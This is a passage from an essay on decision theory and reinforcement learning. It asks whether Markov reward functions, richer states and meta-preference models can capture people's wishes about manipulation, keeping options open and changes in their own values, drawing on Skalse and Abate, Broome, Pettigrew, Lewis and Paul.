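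Abel and colleagues considered a looser standard, under which acceptable policies only need to be near the best and better than all unacceptable ones. Under this standard, reward functions can express some tasks they otherwise couldn't. With two states and two actions, for example, Alice can accept every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. The vocation case still can't be expressed, because the argument from totals doesn't depend on the two steady lives being equally good.

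To find out how common such failures are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward function. A smaller share had one when the acceptable policies were less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they used. Random tasks are a poor guide to how often reward functions fail to capture real wishes, but the trend fits the vocation case, in which the person accepts two very different lives and rejects mixtures of them.

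They also provide a method for settling individual cases. Each requirement that one policy rank above another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. In a small enough model, we can therefore check whether a given wish can be expressed as a Markov reward.

One of their counterexamples raises a problem that recording the past doesn't solve. Two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches must have the same value, but people can care about such differences. Someone may want to be a person who would never betray a friend, even if nobody will ever ask them to. A disloyal person who is never tempted can act just as a loyal person would in the same circumstances all their life, so a score based on what people do and what happens to them can't distinguish the two. The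 state would have to describe the person's dispositions as well. Omitting dispositions matters because moral character, which people rate as more essential to who someone is than memory or preferences, consists largely of what a person would do.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences between lotteries whose prizes are histories, and give five axioms:

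- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or considers them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- *Continuity.* If the person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
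- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Let *t*A be A with the step *t* placed in front of it. The person is then indifferent between a lottery that gives *t*A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and one that gives *t*B with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise.

The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth lets us break a utility function over histories into Markov rewards for separate steps. Here γ, the discount factor for the step *t*, lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. When γ is 1, the fifth axiom requires that, on a fair coin flip, getting *t*A on heads and B on tails is exactly as good as getting *t*B on heads and A on tails.

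We can see what this rules out by writing the two lotteries in terms of utility and multiplying through by 1 + γ:

*u*(*t*A) + γ *u*(B) = *u*(*t*B) + γ *u*(A), and so

*u*(*t*A) − *u*(*t*B) = γ (*u*(A) − *u*(B)).

Putting a step in front of two histories can therefore shrink or remove the preference between them, but never reverse it. Let A be a decade as a poet and B a decade as a doctor. The person who wants to stay with their first vocation prefers A to B after a decade as a poet, and B to A after a decade as a doctor. One of these preferences must conflict with how they rank A and B with no step in front, so they violate the axiom even if each first vocation has its own discount factor.

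The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others, and whether it is true of a particular goal can depend on how we describe that goal. If we describe the second decade as "poet, having started as a poet", it cannot follow a first decade as a doctor, so the comparison that caused the problem no longer arises.

Wishes about oneself can also conflict with the classical axioms. For example, someone might be equally happy as a poet or a doctor but hate to have a coin toss decide between them. The independence axiom implies that any lottery between two equally good lives is as good as either of them. This person's preference satisfies the axiom only if a life decided by a coin toss counts as different from the same life decided another way.

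Completeness is a strong demand for anyone comparing lives that would give them different values. Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". His version of maximisation requires only that people choose an option that isn't worse than any other available, so someone who can't compare two lives can choose either. But their choice doesn't show that they consider the chosen life better, and we would be wrong to give that life a higher number because they chose it.

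### Refusing to trade

The continuity axiom rules out preferences that put freedom from manipulation before everything else. Suppose someone ranks plans by expected manipulation and uses their own welfare only to break ties. They prefer a free life with welfare 10 to a free life with welfare 5, and prefer both to a life under manipulation. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst of these lives to be exactly as good as the middle one, but none is, because even a tiny chance of manipulation makes the lottery worse.

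Skalse and Abate study preferences of this kind by scoring each policy with several reward functions at once, such as one for freedom and one for welfare. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. A strict order of priority doesn't meet this condition except in degenerate cases, and neither does a threshold, such as keeping the chance of losing one's values below 1% and otherwise living as well as possible.

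A weighted sum always lets a gain in one term offset a loss in another. If manipulation subtracts 1,000 points, a one in 10,000 risk of it subtracts 0.1 points on average, so the person should accept that risk for one extra point of welfare. A larger penalty only reduces the risk they will accept for that point.

A reward function can still express an absolute priority on avoiding manipulation when there are only a few plans to choose from. If any two plans that differ in their risk of manipulation differ by at least one percentage point, and welfare never varies by more than 100 units, a penalty above 10,000 for manipulation will rank them all correctly. The theorem, however, covers every possible policy, including those that choose at random, and the differences in risk between these can be arbitrarily small. Few people are likely to have such an absolute priority anyway, because it would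 rule out even activities with a small risk of manipulation, such as reading a newspaper.

Some people tolerate small changes in themselves but dread large ones. Suppose losing one commitment costs someone 1 point, losing two costs 4 and losing four costs 16. They would rather lose two for certain than toss a coin between losing none and losing four, which costs 8 on average. A Markov reward can't express this by adding up losses, because the cost of each loss depends on how many came before. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if the totals from two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, one total is a rescaled version of the other. Switching between them therefore can't add an aversion to risk. Adding a count of past losses to the state would solve this problem too.

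### Keeping options open

Two novices live the same contented life in different monasteries. The first could leave at any time. The second has an abbot who would lock the gate if he tried to leave, but he never tries and never finds out. Their histories are the same, but most people would rather be the first novice.

Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back. To represent such tasks, they use a reward of the form R(*s*, *a*, τ), where the additional input τ is the transition function, which describes where every action would lead from every state.

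Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment an ordinary reward can express the same task. We could list every state from which the novice can still leave, and penalise all the others. But no single ordinary reward can express the task in all environments, unless the task didn't really depend on τ. For example, the list for a monastery with an open gate is wrong for one with a locked gate. They also argue that writing such lists is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is usually meant to let an agent learn in an environment nobody has described to it.

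The paper sketches an alternative but does not implement it. The agent learns a side task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the start state, which provides a running estimate, *V*, of how well it could return there if it tried. The main reward for each step is multiplied by a number that is 0 when *V* is 0 and approaches 1 as *V* grows, so the agent gets no reward in states from which it can't return.

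The same method can keep an agent away from dangerous places. Suppose a recovering gambler wants to avoid being near a casino. We define a side task that gives a reward of 1 for entering one, with a discount factor of 0.7, and subtract the side task's value from the main reward. This lowers the main reward by 1 when the gambler is one step from the door, and by 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, at five steps away.

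Measuring whether a person can return to their old outlook looks like a promising way to express part of the wish not to be changed, since many people would be more willing to try a new outlook if they could go back. But the measure ignores whether the changed person would want to return. Suppose the pill that makes a generous person love comfort comes with an antidote. *V* is high because the antidote would work, yet a lover of comfort who judges by their current values will refuse to take it. A person worried about losing their values probably wants more than an antidote they would later refuse.

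### The triviality objection

Adding information to the state handles Ruth's threats, the first vocation, untested loyalty and the locked gate, but the method works so easily that its success may not show much. Like the reward for doing whatever one would have done anyway, a reward of 0 for following a fixed rule and −1 for departing from it makes that rule the best policy, whatever the rule is. Skalse and Abate use this construction in a proof about which sets of policies can be optimal, and they call the question of expressing a task rather trivial if the only requirement is that the desired policy be optimal.

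If the state includes the whole past, the construction also covers plans that depend on the past. It can produce a reward function for someone who resists every attempt to change them, for someone who always gives in, and for someone who changes religion for an arbitrary reason, such as rain. So the claim that a wish for autonomy "can be expressed as a reward function" is uninformative about autonomy if it means only that some reward makes autonomous conduct optimal.

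Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that a reward function rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Their reason is that an agent in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy, so it needs the right preferences among those it does find. The trivial reward fails this test because, if Ruth's rule is to listen politely and think for herself, it deducts the same one point for losing patience with a dull lecture as for submitting to a threat.

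We can also require one function to work in many situations. Abel and colleagues show that this restricts which tasks a reward can express, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. Someone who has to write a new function for every situation is recording judgements they have already made. If a function gets unfamiliar cases right, that is better evidence that it follows what the person cares about.

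Both requirements leave a loophole. If we can treat any two histories as different outcomes, we can record a person's verdict on each history in every environment and call the result a utility function. To close this loophole, we have to limit which differences between histories count.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed such a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying home, because staying home would be cowardly, so his preferences seem to go in a circle.

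Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is a worse one. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences no longer form a circle. But anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency by splitting outcomes this way, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is consistent if cowardice is a good reason to think worse of staying at home. Otherwise, he has to count both ways of staying at home as one outcome, and his preferences are irrational.

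By this standard, being persuaded of a belief and being threatened into it are different outcomes, since hardly anyone thinks it irrational to care which happened. Being persuaded on a Tuesday or on a Wednesday normally counts as the same outcome. The standard is less helpful in disputed cases. Some people mind acquiring a conviction from a pill even if they chose to take it, and others think that only the conviction matters. Whoever writes the reward function has to decide whether the first group's preference is reasonable before deciding whether the function may express it. Having to judge this is also a difficulty for followers of David Hume, who hold that rationality requires consistent preferences but that no preference is irrational because of its content. Broome argues that without some limits on content, the demand for consistency is empty.

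Even when outcomes are described finely, some moral views can't be expressed as a ranking of them. In "Consequentialize This" (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown considers the claim that every moral view is equivalent to a ranking of outcomes plus an instruction to bring about the best one available. He argues that a view must meet three conditions to have this form, and that each condition rules out some moral views. The view has to give everyone the same ranking, it can never imply that all the available options are wrong, and its verdicts in different choices have to fit together in a way he calls dominance.

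Two of these violations could easily come up in thinking about autonomy. Someone may believe that they should not manipulate a friend, even to prevent two strangers from manipulating their own friends, and that the strangers have the same duty. Each person then has a special reason not to manipulate anyone themselves, so each needs a separate ranking of outcomes. A reward function can represent one person's ranking, but a single function can't represent everyone's.

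The other case is a parent who thinks they wrong their child by shaping the child's values without consent, but would also wrong the child by leaving those values to chance. A reward function can't represent the parent's belief that nothing they could do would be right. We can give every option a negative number, but a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, and maximising reward means choosing the least bad option and counting it as right.

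### What richer states cost

Adding detail to the state makes it easier to represent what a person wants but harder to explain it. If we record twenty yes-or-no facts about how someone came to a belief, such as whether anyone lied to them and whether they had agreed to listen, each belief has 2²⁰ possible backgrounds, or just over a million. If each background can have its own reward, we can fit any choices the person has made so far, but we can't infer anything from those choices about backgrounds they haven't met.

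We could instead let each fact add or subtract a fixed amount, which requires only twenty numbers. But then consent has the same value whatever else happened, so the function can't express the view that a drug which changes someone's values is acceptable with consent and outrageous without it. Separate rewards for each decade can't express the wish to stay with a first vocation for the same reason.

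A compromise is to record only the few facts on which the person's preference depends. Skalse and Abate mention *reward machines*, which add a small automaton to the reward function. The vocation case needs only three states, "no choice yet", "started as a poet" and "started as a doctor", so it is easy to see what the function rewards. A machine for Ruth would need a state for "acting under threat". Specifying which events trigger that state would require a definition of coercion, with its partly moral baseline.

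To use a reward function for guidance, somebody has to learn it and observe what it depends on. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. A person also lives through any long history only once, so a learner gets very few chances to see how that person judges it. The facts that matter most may also be missing from the record. If Ruth's husband conditions her covertly, a function that penalises conditioning will give the right score only if whoever applies it already knows about the conditioning.

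Most methods for learning what people want avoid these drawbacks by fitting a single Markov reward to the data, as Skalse and Abate observe. But if a learner had Ruth's four scores and no record of March, its data would rate a change of mind in June at +4 in some cases and −3 in others. If arguments and threats are equally common, the best single number is the average, +0.5. That reward would imply that Ruth mildly likes having her mind changed, and would favour changing it even after her employer had threatened her.

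## Preferences about one's own preferences

Ruth's scores depend on how her mind changes. People also care which values they hold, however they came to hold them. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything, including his reading, his career and his conversations with friends, and gives no value to frivolity. When his friends joke among themselves, he knows he could join in and would enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he feels sure that his preferences would drift towards hers if he spent more time with her.

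The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a simple way to write down such wishes in "Preference Among Preferences" (1974). He treated the things people prefer as sentences. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of a further preference. A reluctant smoker then has two preferences:

- smoking over abstaining;
- (preferring abstaining to smoking) over (preferring smoking to abstaining).

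These don't contradict each other, because one ranks things to do and the other ranks things to want.

Amartya Sen proposed a similar structure for economics in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists usually give a person a single ranking and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Sen replied that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He proposed a richer structure that includes *metarankings*, or rankings of rankings. Giang, for example, could rank tonight's options by what he would enjoy (jokes first), by what he values (a serious debate first) or by what Gail values (a bit of both). His metaranking puts Gail's ranking at the top, although he doesn't yet follow it.

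### Wanting a value, believing in it and finding it useful

"I wish I valued frivolity more" could mean at least three things. Giang may believe that Gail is right about what matters. He may think that people would enjoy his company more if he had a lighter outlook. Or he may simply want to be someone with that outlook. We can tell these apart by asking what would end the wish. If he only wants company, learning to laugh convincingly at jokes he despises would be enough. If he thinks Gail is right, a good argument that jokes are worthless should end it. If the wish would survive both, he wants the outlook for its own sake.

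Pretence doesn't always work. In the marble example, and in similar cases that MacIntosh (1992) discusses in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, a person may gain only by really changing their preferences. If Giang's friends can always tell when he is faking, he has a practical reason to acquire a real taste for jokes. His only objection to his present values would still be that they put people off.

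Belief is harder to separate from wanting. Pettigrew considers a theory on which there is one correct utility function and a person's own utilities are their best estimate of it:

*U*(*w*) = the sum, over each function *O* that might be correct, of P(*O* is correct) × *O*(*w*).

Suppose Giang thinks it equally likely that an evening of jokes is really worth 0 or 6. On this theory, his own utility for it is then 3, and would rise to 6 if he became certain that it was worth 6. So Giang can't believe that Gail is right and still give frivolity no value. Either his wish is about something other than correctness, or Pettigrew has misdescribed what Giang values. Pettigrew rejects the theory because it needs an implausibly strong kind of objective value.

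Wanting to have a value can also show itself in different ways. Charlie Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives three readings of the claim that a smoker wants to quit. The smoker might take a pill that stopped them smoking. They might have certain feelings about quitting and talk about it in certain ways. Or, if they were training a very capable AI system to learn what they want, they might edit its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but not an essence. A smoker can fit one reading without fitting another, since plenty of people talk sincerely about quitting but would find a reason not to take the pill today. Anyone assigning a number to a meta-preference has to decide which of these the number should predict.

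### Adding values to the outcome

The most direct way to express a meta-preference is to score pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be, *w*, and the values the person holds in it, *v*. The utility function then has the form *U*(*w*, *v*). With some invented numbers, Giang's might look like this:

| | He has his current values | He has Gail's values |
|---|---|---|
| Serious evening | 8 | 9 |
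| Evening of jokes | 4 | 5 |

Giang prefers serious evenings whichever values he has, and he prefers to have Gail's values whichever kind of evening it is. The table therefore contains both his first-order preference and his meta-preference without inconsistency.

It also gives a reason for wanting to change only a little. With his current values, he is serious every evening and scores 8. With Gail's, he would joke on a fraction *p* of his evenings, and his average would be 9 − 4*p*. If he would joke on one evening in ten, he would score 8.6 and should see more of Gail. If he would joke on half of them, he would score 7 and should keep away. His average would fall below 8 if he joked on more than a quarter of his evenings, because the outlook he admires would then lead to too much joking, which he doesn't admire.

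Without the extra point for having Gail's values, his average after changing would be 8 − 4*p*, which is never better than 8. This would show that rational people always prefer the preferences they already have, and that a reluctant smoker must be confused, only if values mattered solely through the choices they lead to. The instrumental argument depends on the same assumption, but Giang's meta-preference implies that values also matter in another way.

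We can turn *U* into a Markov reward by including Giang's values in each state and scoring every evening from the table. The same method can express a wish to keep one's values, by giving the extra point to the current ones, or a horror of being mad but content, by giving a low score to states in which one is both. It can also express meta-preferences that depend on circumstances. Someone might want to love parenthood if they are a parent but not if they are childless, since the longing would make them miserable. To express this, we have to score each pair of circumstances and values, rather than give each set of values a separate score.

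### Values that refer to themselves

In Giang's table, "Gail's values" is only a label. If *v* is to describe everything a person values, it has to include their meta-preferences, which are attitudes to pairs (*w*, *v*). The description of *v* then refers to a set that contains *v* itself. This is harmless for a short list of labels, but it becomes a problem if the list is meant to include every possible outlook.

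Suppose there are only three outlooks, and each approves or disapproves of people having each of the three.

| | Of having A | Of having B | Of having C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook A | Approves | Disapproves | Approves |
| Outlook B | Approves | Approves | Disapproves |
| Outlook C | Disapproves | Disapproves | Disapproves |

If we reverse each entry on the diagonal, from A's attitude to A through C's attitude to C, we get an outlook that disapproves of A and B but approves of C. It can't be A, because the two disagree about A, and it can't be B or C for the same reason. If we add it to the list as D, every outlook needs an attitude to D, and reversing the new diagonal gives another missing outlook.

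The mathematician Georg Cantor used this argument in 1891, and it also works when the list is infinite. It shows that no set of values can contain every function defined over that same set. The missing outlook approves of exactly those outlooks that don't approve of themselves. A person who had it would approve of having it if and only if they didn't, which is a contradiction.

We can avoid the problem by fixing the list beforehand and accepting that it leaves some outlooks out. This is normal practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, theorists assume that every preference relation ranges over a specified set of things. A model of Giang might need four or five outlooks, and each can have a definite attitude to itself and to all the others. But the modeller has to predict which outlooks will matter, and people may worry most about value changes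 they can't yet imagine.

### Hierarchies of preferences

Game theorists have tried to include as many preferences as possible without running into Cantor's argument. Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, start with two players who don't know each other's plans. One player could predict what the other will do if they knew the other's preferences, but those preferences depend on what the other expects, which depends in turn on the first player's preferences, and so on. Let *S*₀ be the set of basic facts and P(*S*) the set of permitted preferences over *acts*, where an act is like a bet that specifies an outcome for every state in *S*. Each level of the hierarchy then adds preferences about the level below it:

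*S*₁ = *S*₀ × P(*S*₀), *S*₂ = *S*₁ × P(*S*₁), *S*₃ = *S*₂ × P(*S*₂), …

Epstein and Wang show that a set *S* can match *S*₀ × P(*S*) one to one, so that no further levels are needed. Their result requires P(*S*) to contain only "regular" preferences, which satisfy certain technical conditions. If P(*S*) included every ranking of every act, Cantor's argument would make such a set impossible.

One drawback is that the set excludes people whose preferences break the conditions. Di Tillio (2008) says in *Subjective expected utility in games* that Epstein and Wang require preferences to be complete, so their construction excludes anyone who can't compare two of the options. A subtler drawback is that nobody can use the set to study whether people satisfy the conditions, since everyone in it does by construction. Epstein and Wang make this criticism of earlier work that assumed people maximise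 expected utility, and they admit that their own construction still depends on assumptions, though much weaker ones.

Di Tillio requires much less of the preferences. They have to be transitive and rank everything at least as good as itself, but they can leave some pairs unranked. However, he allows only finitely many basic facts and outcomes. The number of acts still grows very fast. With two possible facts and two outcomes, there are four acts and 355 ways to rank them, if we allow ties and unranked pairs. For a single player, the next level then has 2 × 355 = 710 states, and the number of acts that depend on those states has 214 digits.

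His construction avoids Cantor's argument by allowing only acts that each depend on finitely many levels of the hierarchy. This restriction may matter little for people, who seldom have views above the third level. In related work on beliefs, *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) finds that a fairly weak condition is enough to include all beliefs at every finite level, while a stronger one also guarantees the complete infinite hierarchies.

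However, these hierarchies are about bets rather than wishes. If I prefer a bet that pays £10 if Gail likes jokes to one that pays £10 if she doesn't, I have a second-order preference in Di Tillio's sense, even if I don't care what Gail likes. But Giang cares what he himself likes. To represent him, we would have to put values into the outcomes as well as the states, which neither paper does. The two papers show that a set of states can contain preferences over itself if we restrict the preferences enough, but they don't provide a ready-made format for meta-preferences.

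Some ordinary wishes fit badly into any hierarchy with a top level. Suppose someone wants none of their values to change, including this wish itself. A three-level model can protect their tastes at the second level and their attitudes to those tastes at the third, but it has no fourth level to protect the third. The short list of labels handles this wish more easily, because it can give points for keeping outlook A, which includes the wish.

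### Weighting values by meta-preferences

Another format uses meta-preferences as weights. We score an option with each first-order utility function the person could have, multiply each score by a weight for how much the person wants to have that function, and add up the results. Pettigrew calls this the "Utility of Utility Solution" and finds something close to it in a 2006 paper by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit.

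Suppose that in the adoption case, parent values score adopting at 8 and child-free life at 3, while the person's current values score them at 4 and 6. If the person would much rather have parent values, the weights might be 0.7 for parent values and 0.3 for current values:

- adopting: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8;
- child-free life: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9.

They should therefore adopt, even though they currently prefer not to. If parent values instead have a weight of 0.2 and current values 0.8, adopting scores 4.8 and staying child-free scores 5.4, so they should stay child-free. The two options tie when parent values have a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29. This is well below a half because adopting scores 5 points higher than staying child-free under parent values, but only 2 points lower under current values. Comparing these differences makes sense only if both sets of values use the same scale.

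Finding the weights is difficult. If we derive them from second-order utilities, we can add the same constant to every utility without changing the preferences represented. Suppose the person gives a second-order utility of 2 to having parent values and 8 to having their current ones, for weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Adding 10 to both gives 12 and 18, or weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Adopting now then scores 5.6 and child-free life 4.8, so the recommendation reverses although the person's meta-preferences are the same. The weights must therefore measure something more than how the person ranks sets of values, such as how much each set ought to count.

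The weighted sum also does not depend on which values the person will actually have. If someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 learned that they would never warm to parenthood, adopting would still score 6.8. *U*(*w*, *v*) can give a low score to being a parent who wishes they weren't, so it handles this case better.

### When the weights change too

Adopting a child may change a person's meta-preferences along with their tastes. Suppose they have weights of 0.2 and 0.8 while child-free but would have 0.7 and 0.3 as a parent.

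| | Weights held while child-free | Weights held as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Stay child-free | 5.4 | 3.9 |

Whichever option they choose, they will afterwards have the weights that support it. Pettigrew also describes the reverse, in which someone rejects whatever values they have. They wish they had a parent's values while they are child-free, but would want their old values back if they became a parent. In both cases we have to ask which weights should count. We could appeal to third-order preferences, but adopting a child may change those too, and Pettigrew warns of an infinite regress.

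The regress is sometimes harmless, for example when people with each outlook give the other some weight and use the same weights at every higher level. Suppose the child-free person gives parent values a weight of 0.2 and the parent gives them 0.7. If the child-free person replaces their weight with an average of 0.7 and 0.2, using their current weights for the two outlooks, it becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. Repeating this gives 0.35, then 0.375, and approaches 0.4. Starting from the parent's 0.7, the same procedure gives 0.55, then 0.475, and also approaches 0.4. Both people therefore end up with the same weight, at which both favour adopting. The statistician Morris DeGroot used this calculation in 1974 for groups whose members give weight to one another's opinions.

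But if each outlook gives all the weight to itself, adding higher levels of preference changes nothing. Such weighting is probably common among people who dread a change of values, since part of what they dread is becoming someone who approves of it. People also need not use the same weights at every level, and hardly anyone has third-order preferences precise enough for the calculation.

Acting on meta-preferences can also change a person much more than they intended. Steiner points out that someone who acts to change their preferences, for example by developing more empathy, will probably change what they want to become next. He compares this to water flowing downhill. It might stop at a nearby lake, which represents a somewhat altered and more consistent version of the same person, or run all the way to the ocean, a bland state that many different people could end up in.

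Suppose Giang gives frivolity a weight *f*, which starts at 0, and he now wants it to be 0.1. In one version of his future, he always wants to move halfway from his current weight to 0.2, so *f* goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 and stays below 0.2. In another, he always wants to add 0.1 to *f*, and after ten steps he cares about nothing but frivolity. Both versions of Giang want the same thing today, so to tell them apart we would need to know how his meta-preferences will develop. The present Giang would surely want to know this before he calls Gail. Steiner adds that real changes can come in sudden jumps, which makes it hard even to say which outcomes are nearby.

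### Why the higher preference should win

The weighted sum lets meta-preferences overrule first-order preferences, which philosophers have questioned since Frankfurt made it central to his account of autonomy. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it has two conflicting desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't show which should prevail. Marilyn Friedman argued in 1986 that a person's highest principles can be products of their upbringing, and that lower desires that conflict with those principles may better express who the person is.

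Most people think that the reluctant smoker should follow the higher preference. But if a gay man's church taught him that his desires are shameful, and he sincerely wishes he didn't have them, many people would say that his wish ought to change. Both men have the same arrangement of preferences, so the arrangement can't explain why the two cases differ.

Pettigrew compares the conflict to inconsistent beliefs. If I believe that the temperature is below 15°C and also deny that it is below 30°C, I have made a mistake, but I could correct it by giving up either belief. Giang can likewise resolve his conflict by learning to like jokes or by accepting his seriousness. Pettigrew sees "no principled reason" to prefer changing the lower preference.

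One could argue that meta-preferences deserve more weight because people form them through reflection. Pettigrew accepts that reflection can remove irrationality, for example by showing someone that their preferences are circular. But he asks by what standard reflection could improve values that are already rational, the old values or the new ones. The argument also supports giving more weight to any preference formed through reflection, which need not be a meta-preference. Giang may have thought carefully about seriousness for years, and it may have been at a party last week that he picked up his wish to be more like Gail.

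David Lewis gives another reply in his 1989 symposium paper *Dispositional theories of value*. He defines a value, roughly, as anything that people would tend to value under ideal conditions, and he takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wants to be rid of the craving desires the drug without valuing it. If Lewis is right, the higher preference has authority over the lower one because it expresses what the person values, not just what they happen to want. Unlike Pettigrew, Lewis would then describe Giang as someone who already values some frivolity but doesn't yet desire it.

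This explains well why we side with the smoker's wish to quit, but it is less convincing as an answer to Watson. Someone who sides with the craving can agree to call the other desire "valuing" and still ask why valuing should take priority. The definition also stops at the second level for no obvious reason. Pettigrew's music lover wishes they preferred Handel to a television talent show, but hates the snobbery in that wish. By Lewis's definition, they value Handel even though they would prefer not to.

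The ideal conditions in Lewis's account may be more helpful than the definition of valuing. They require, roughly, imagining as fully and vividly as possible what having the thing would be like. A wish that persists after this has a better claim to authority than one based on a vague or mistaken picture. The man ashamed of his desires might stop wishing them away if he vividly imagined life in a happy relationship, while the smoker would probably still want to quit after imagining life without cigarettes. But we could test first-order preferences the same way, and Giang might lose his contempt for jokes after vividly imagining Gail's life. The test therefore favours well-informed preferences at any level.

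We could also do without a general rule of priority, because *U*(*w*, *v*) treats a meta-preference as one more thing the person cares about, to be weighed by its strength. Giang's meta-preference is worth 1 point, which outweighs joking on one evening in ten but not on half of them. This fits Steiner's view that meta-preferences are a subset of preferences. But if strength settles the conflict, the smoker's craving wins whenever it is strong enough, and many smokers would object to that. They could still ask us to measure strength over a whole year rather than at the moment they reach for a cigarette, since a craving passes and the wish to quit is usually still there the next morning.

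### The believer who wants to go on believing

Watson himself suggested that authority belongs to a person's judgements about what is good, whatever they desire. This requires us to separate what people judge to be true from what they want, which can be difficult, as Armstrong's example of a religious believer shows. The believer wants to keep believing and flinches from sceptical arguments, while trusting their deity to protect them from doubt.

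Suppose the believer values having true beliefs about the deity at *T* and keeping their faith at *F*. Let *q* be the probability that the deity exists. If it does, it will protect their faith, and if it doesn't, the sceptical arguments will destroy it. The expected scores are:

- looking at the arguments: *q*(*T* + *F*) + (1 − *q*)*T* = *T* + *qF*;
- avoiding them: *q*(*T* + *F*) + (1 − *q*)*F* = *qT* + *F*.

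Looking is better by (1 − *q*)(*T* − *F*). For a sceptic, *q* is close to 0, so the difference is close to *T* − *F* and depends on whether the believer cares more about truth or about faith. But for a believer who is completely certain, *q* is 1 and the difference is zero whatever *T* and *F* are. This believer can sincerely say that they want the truth and that they never want to doubt, because they think they will never have to choose. Asking which they would give up requires them to imagine that their deity doesn't exist, and they may have no settled answer.

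Believers who avoid the arguments may be less sure than they claim and care more about faith than truth, since a completely certain believer would have no reason to avoid them. Someone who cares only about truth might also avoid them. Suppose this person is 95% confident that the deity exists, no longer counts on its protection, and thinks there is a 10% chance that clever arguments would mislead them even if it does exist. Examining the arguments would correct a false belief with probability 0.05 and destroy a true one with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so avoiding them is more likely to leave the person with a true belief. The two kinds of believer behave the same way but differ in what they value and in what they expect the arguments to do to them.

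If the state includes beliefs as well as values, we can write down a reward function for either believer, but this doesn't tell us which of the two we have. We also have to choose a value of *q* to work out what would satisfy them, and the choice is not neutral. If we use the sceptic's value, serving someone's wish for truth means taking away a faith they explicitly asked to keep, while using the believer's may shelter them from a truth they explicitly asked to learn.

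When there are several ways to formalise what people want, Armstrong would prefer people to pick the less destructive and less self-destructive ones. The believer might also have a preference about how their wants are formalised, and object to any formula that treats the existence of their deity as a probability someone else can fill in.

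## Which values should decide when values will change

Meta-preferences can't settle every choice about a change of values, because they may change too. Someone who expects to value different things in ten years has to decide whether to choose by the values they hold now, the values they will hold when they live with the result, or some combination of the two.

Sometimes a person's values will change whatever they choose. Parfit's young nobleman expects to lose his ideals and can only limit what his older self does as a result, so he signs his future estate over to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to revoke the gift. In Pettigrew's retelling, the older man asks her to revoke it. People can normally release someone from a promise made to them, so her reason for refusing is puzzling. Parfit's explanation is that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person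 from the one who received the promise. He therefore can't cancel it, just as I couldn't release my father from a promise to my mother. This gives the wife a reason to keep her word, but it doesn't show that the young man was entitled to ask for the promise, since on this view he was giving away someone else's estate.

In other cases, the choice itself changes the chooser. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's paper "Big Decisions" (2006) is about choices of this kind, such as whether to become a parent. Pettigrew gives two cases in which asking which option one would be glad to have taken fails to settle the choice. Cheragh has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. (The philosopher Krister Bykvist has a similar example about marriage.) Deborah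 has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The virus will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

### Values that nobody can know beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a further difficulty. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if people learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise, such as what durian tastes like. It is *personally* transformative if it changes their core preferences or sense of who they are. Becoming a parent is often both. People who don't yet know what parenthood will be like for them can't give it a utility, so Paul concludes that they can't decide rationally, in the usual way, whether to have a child.

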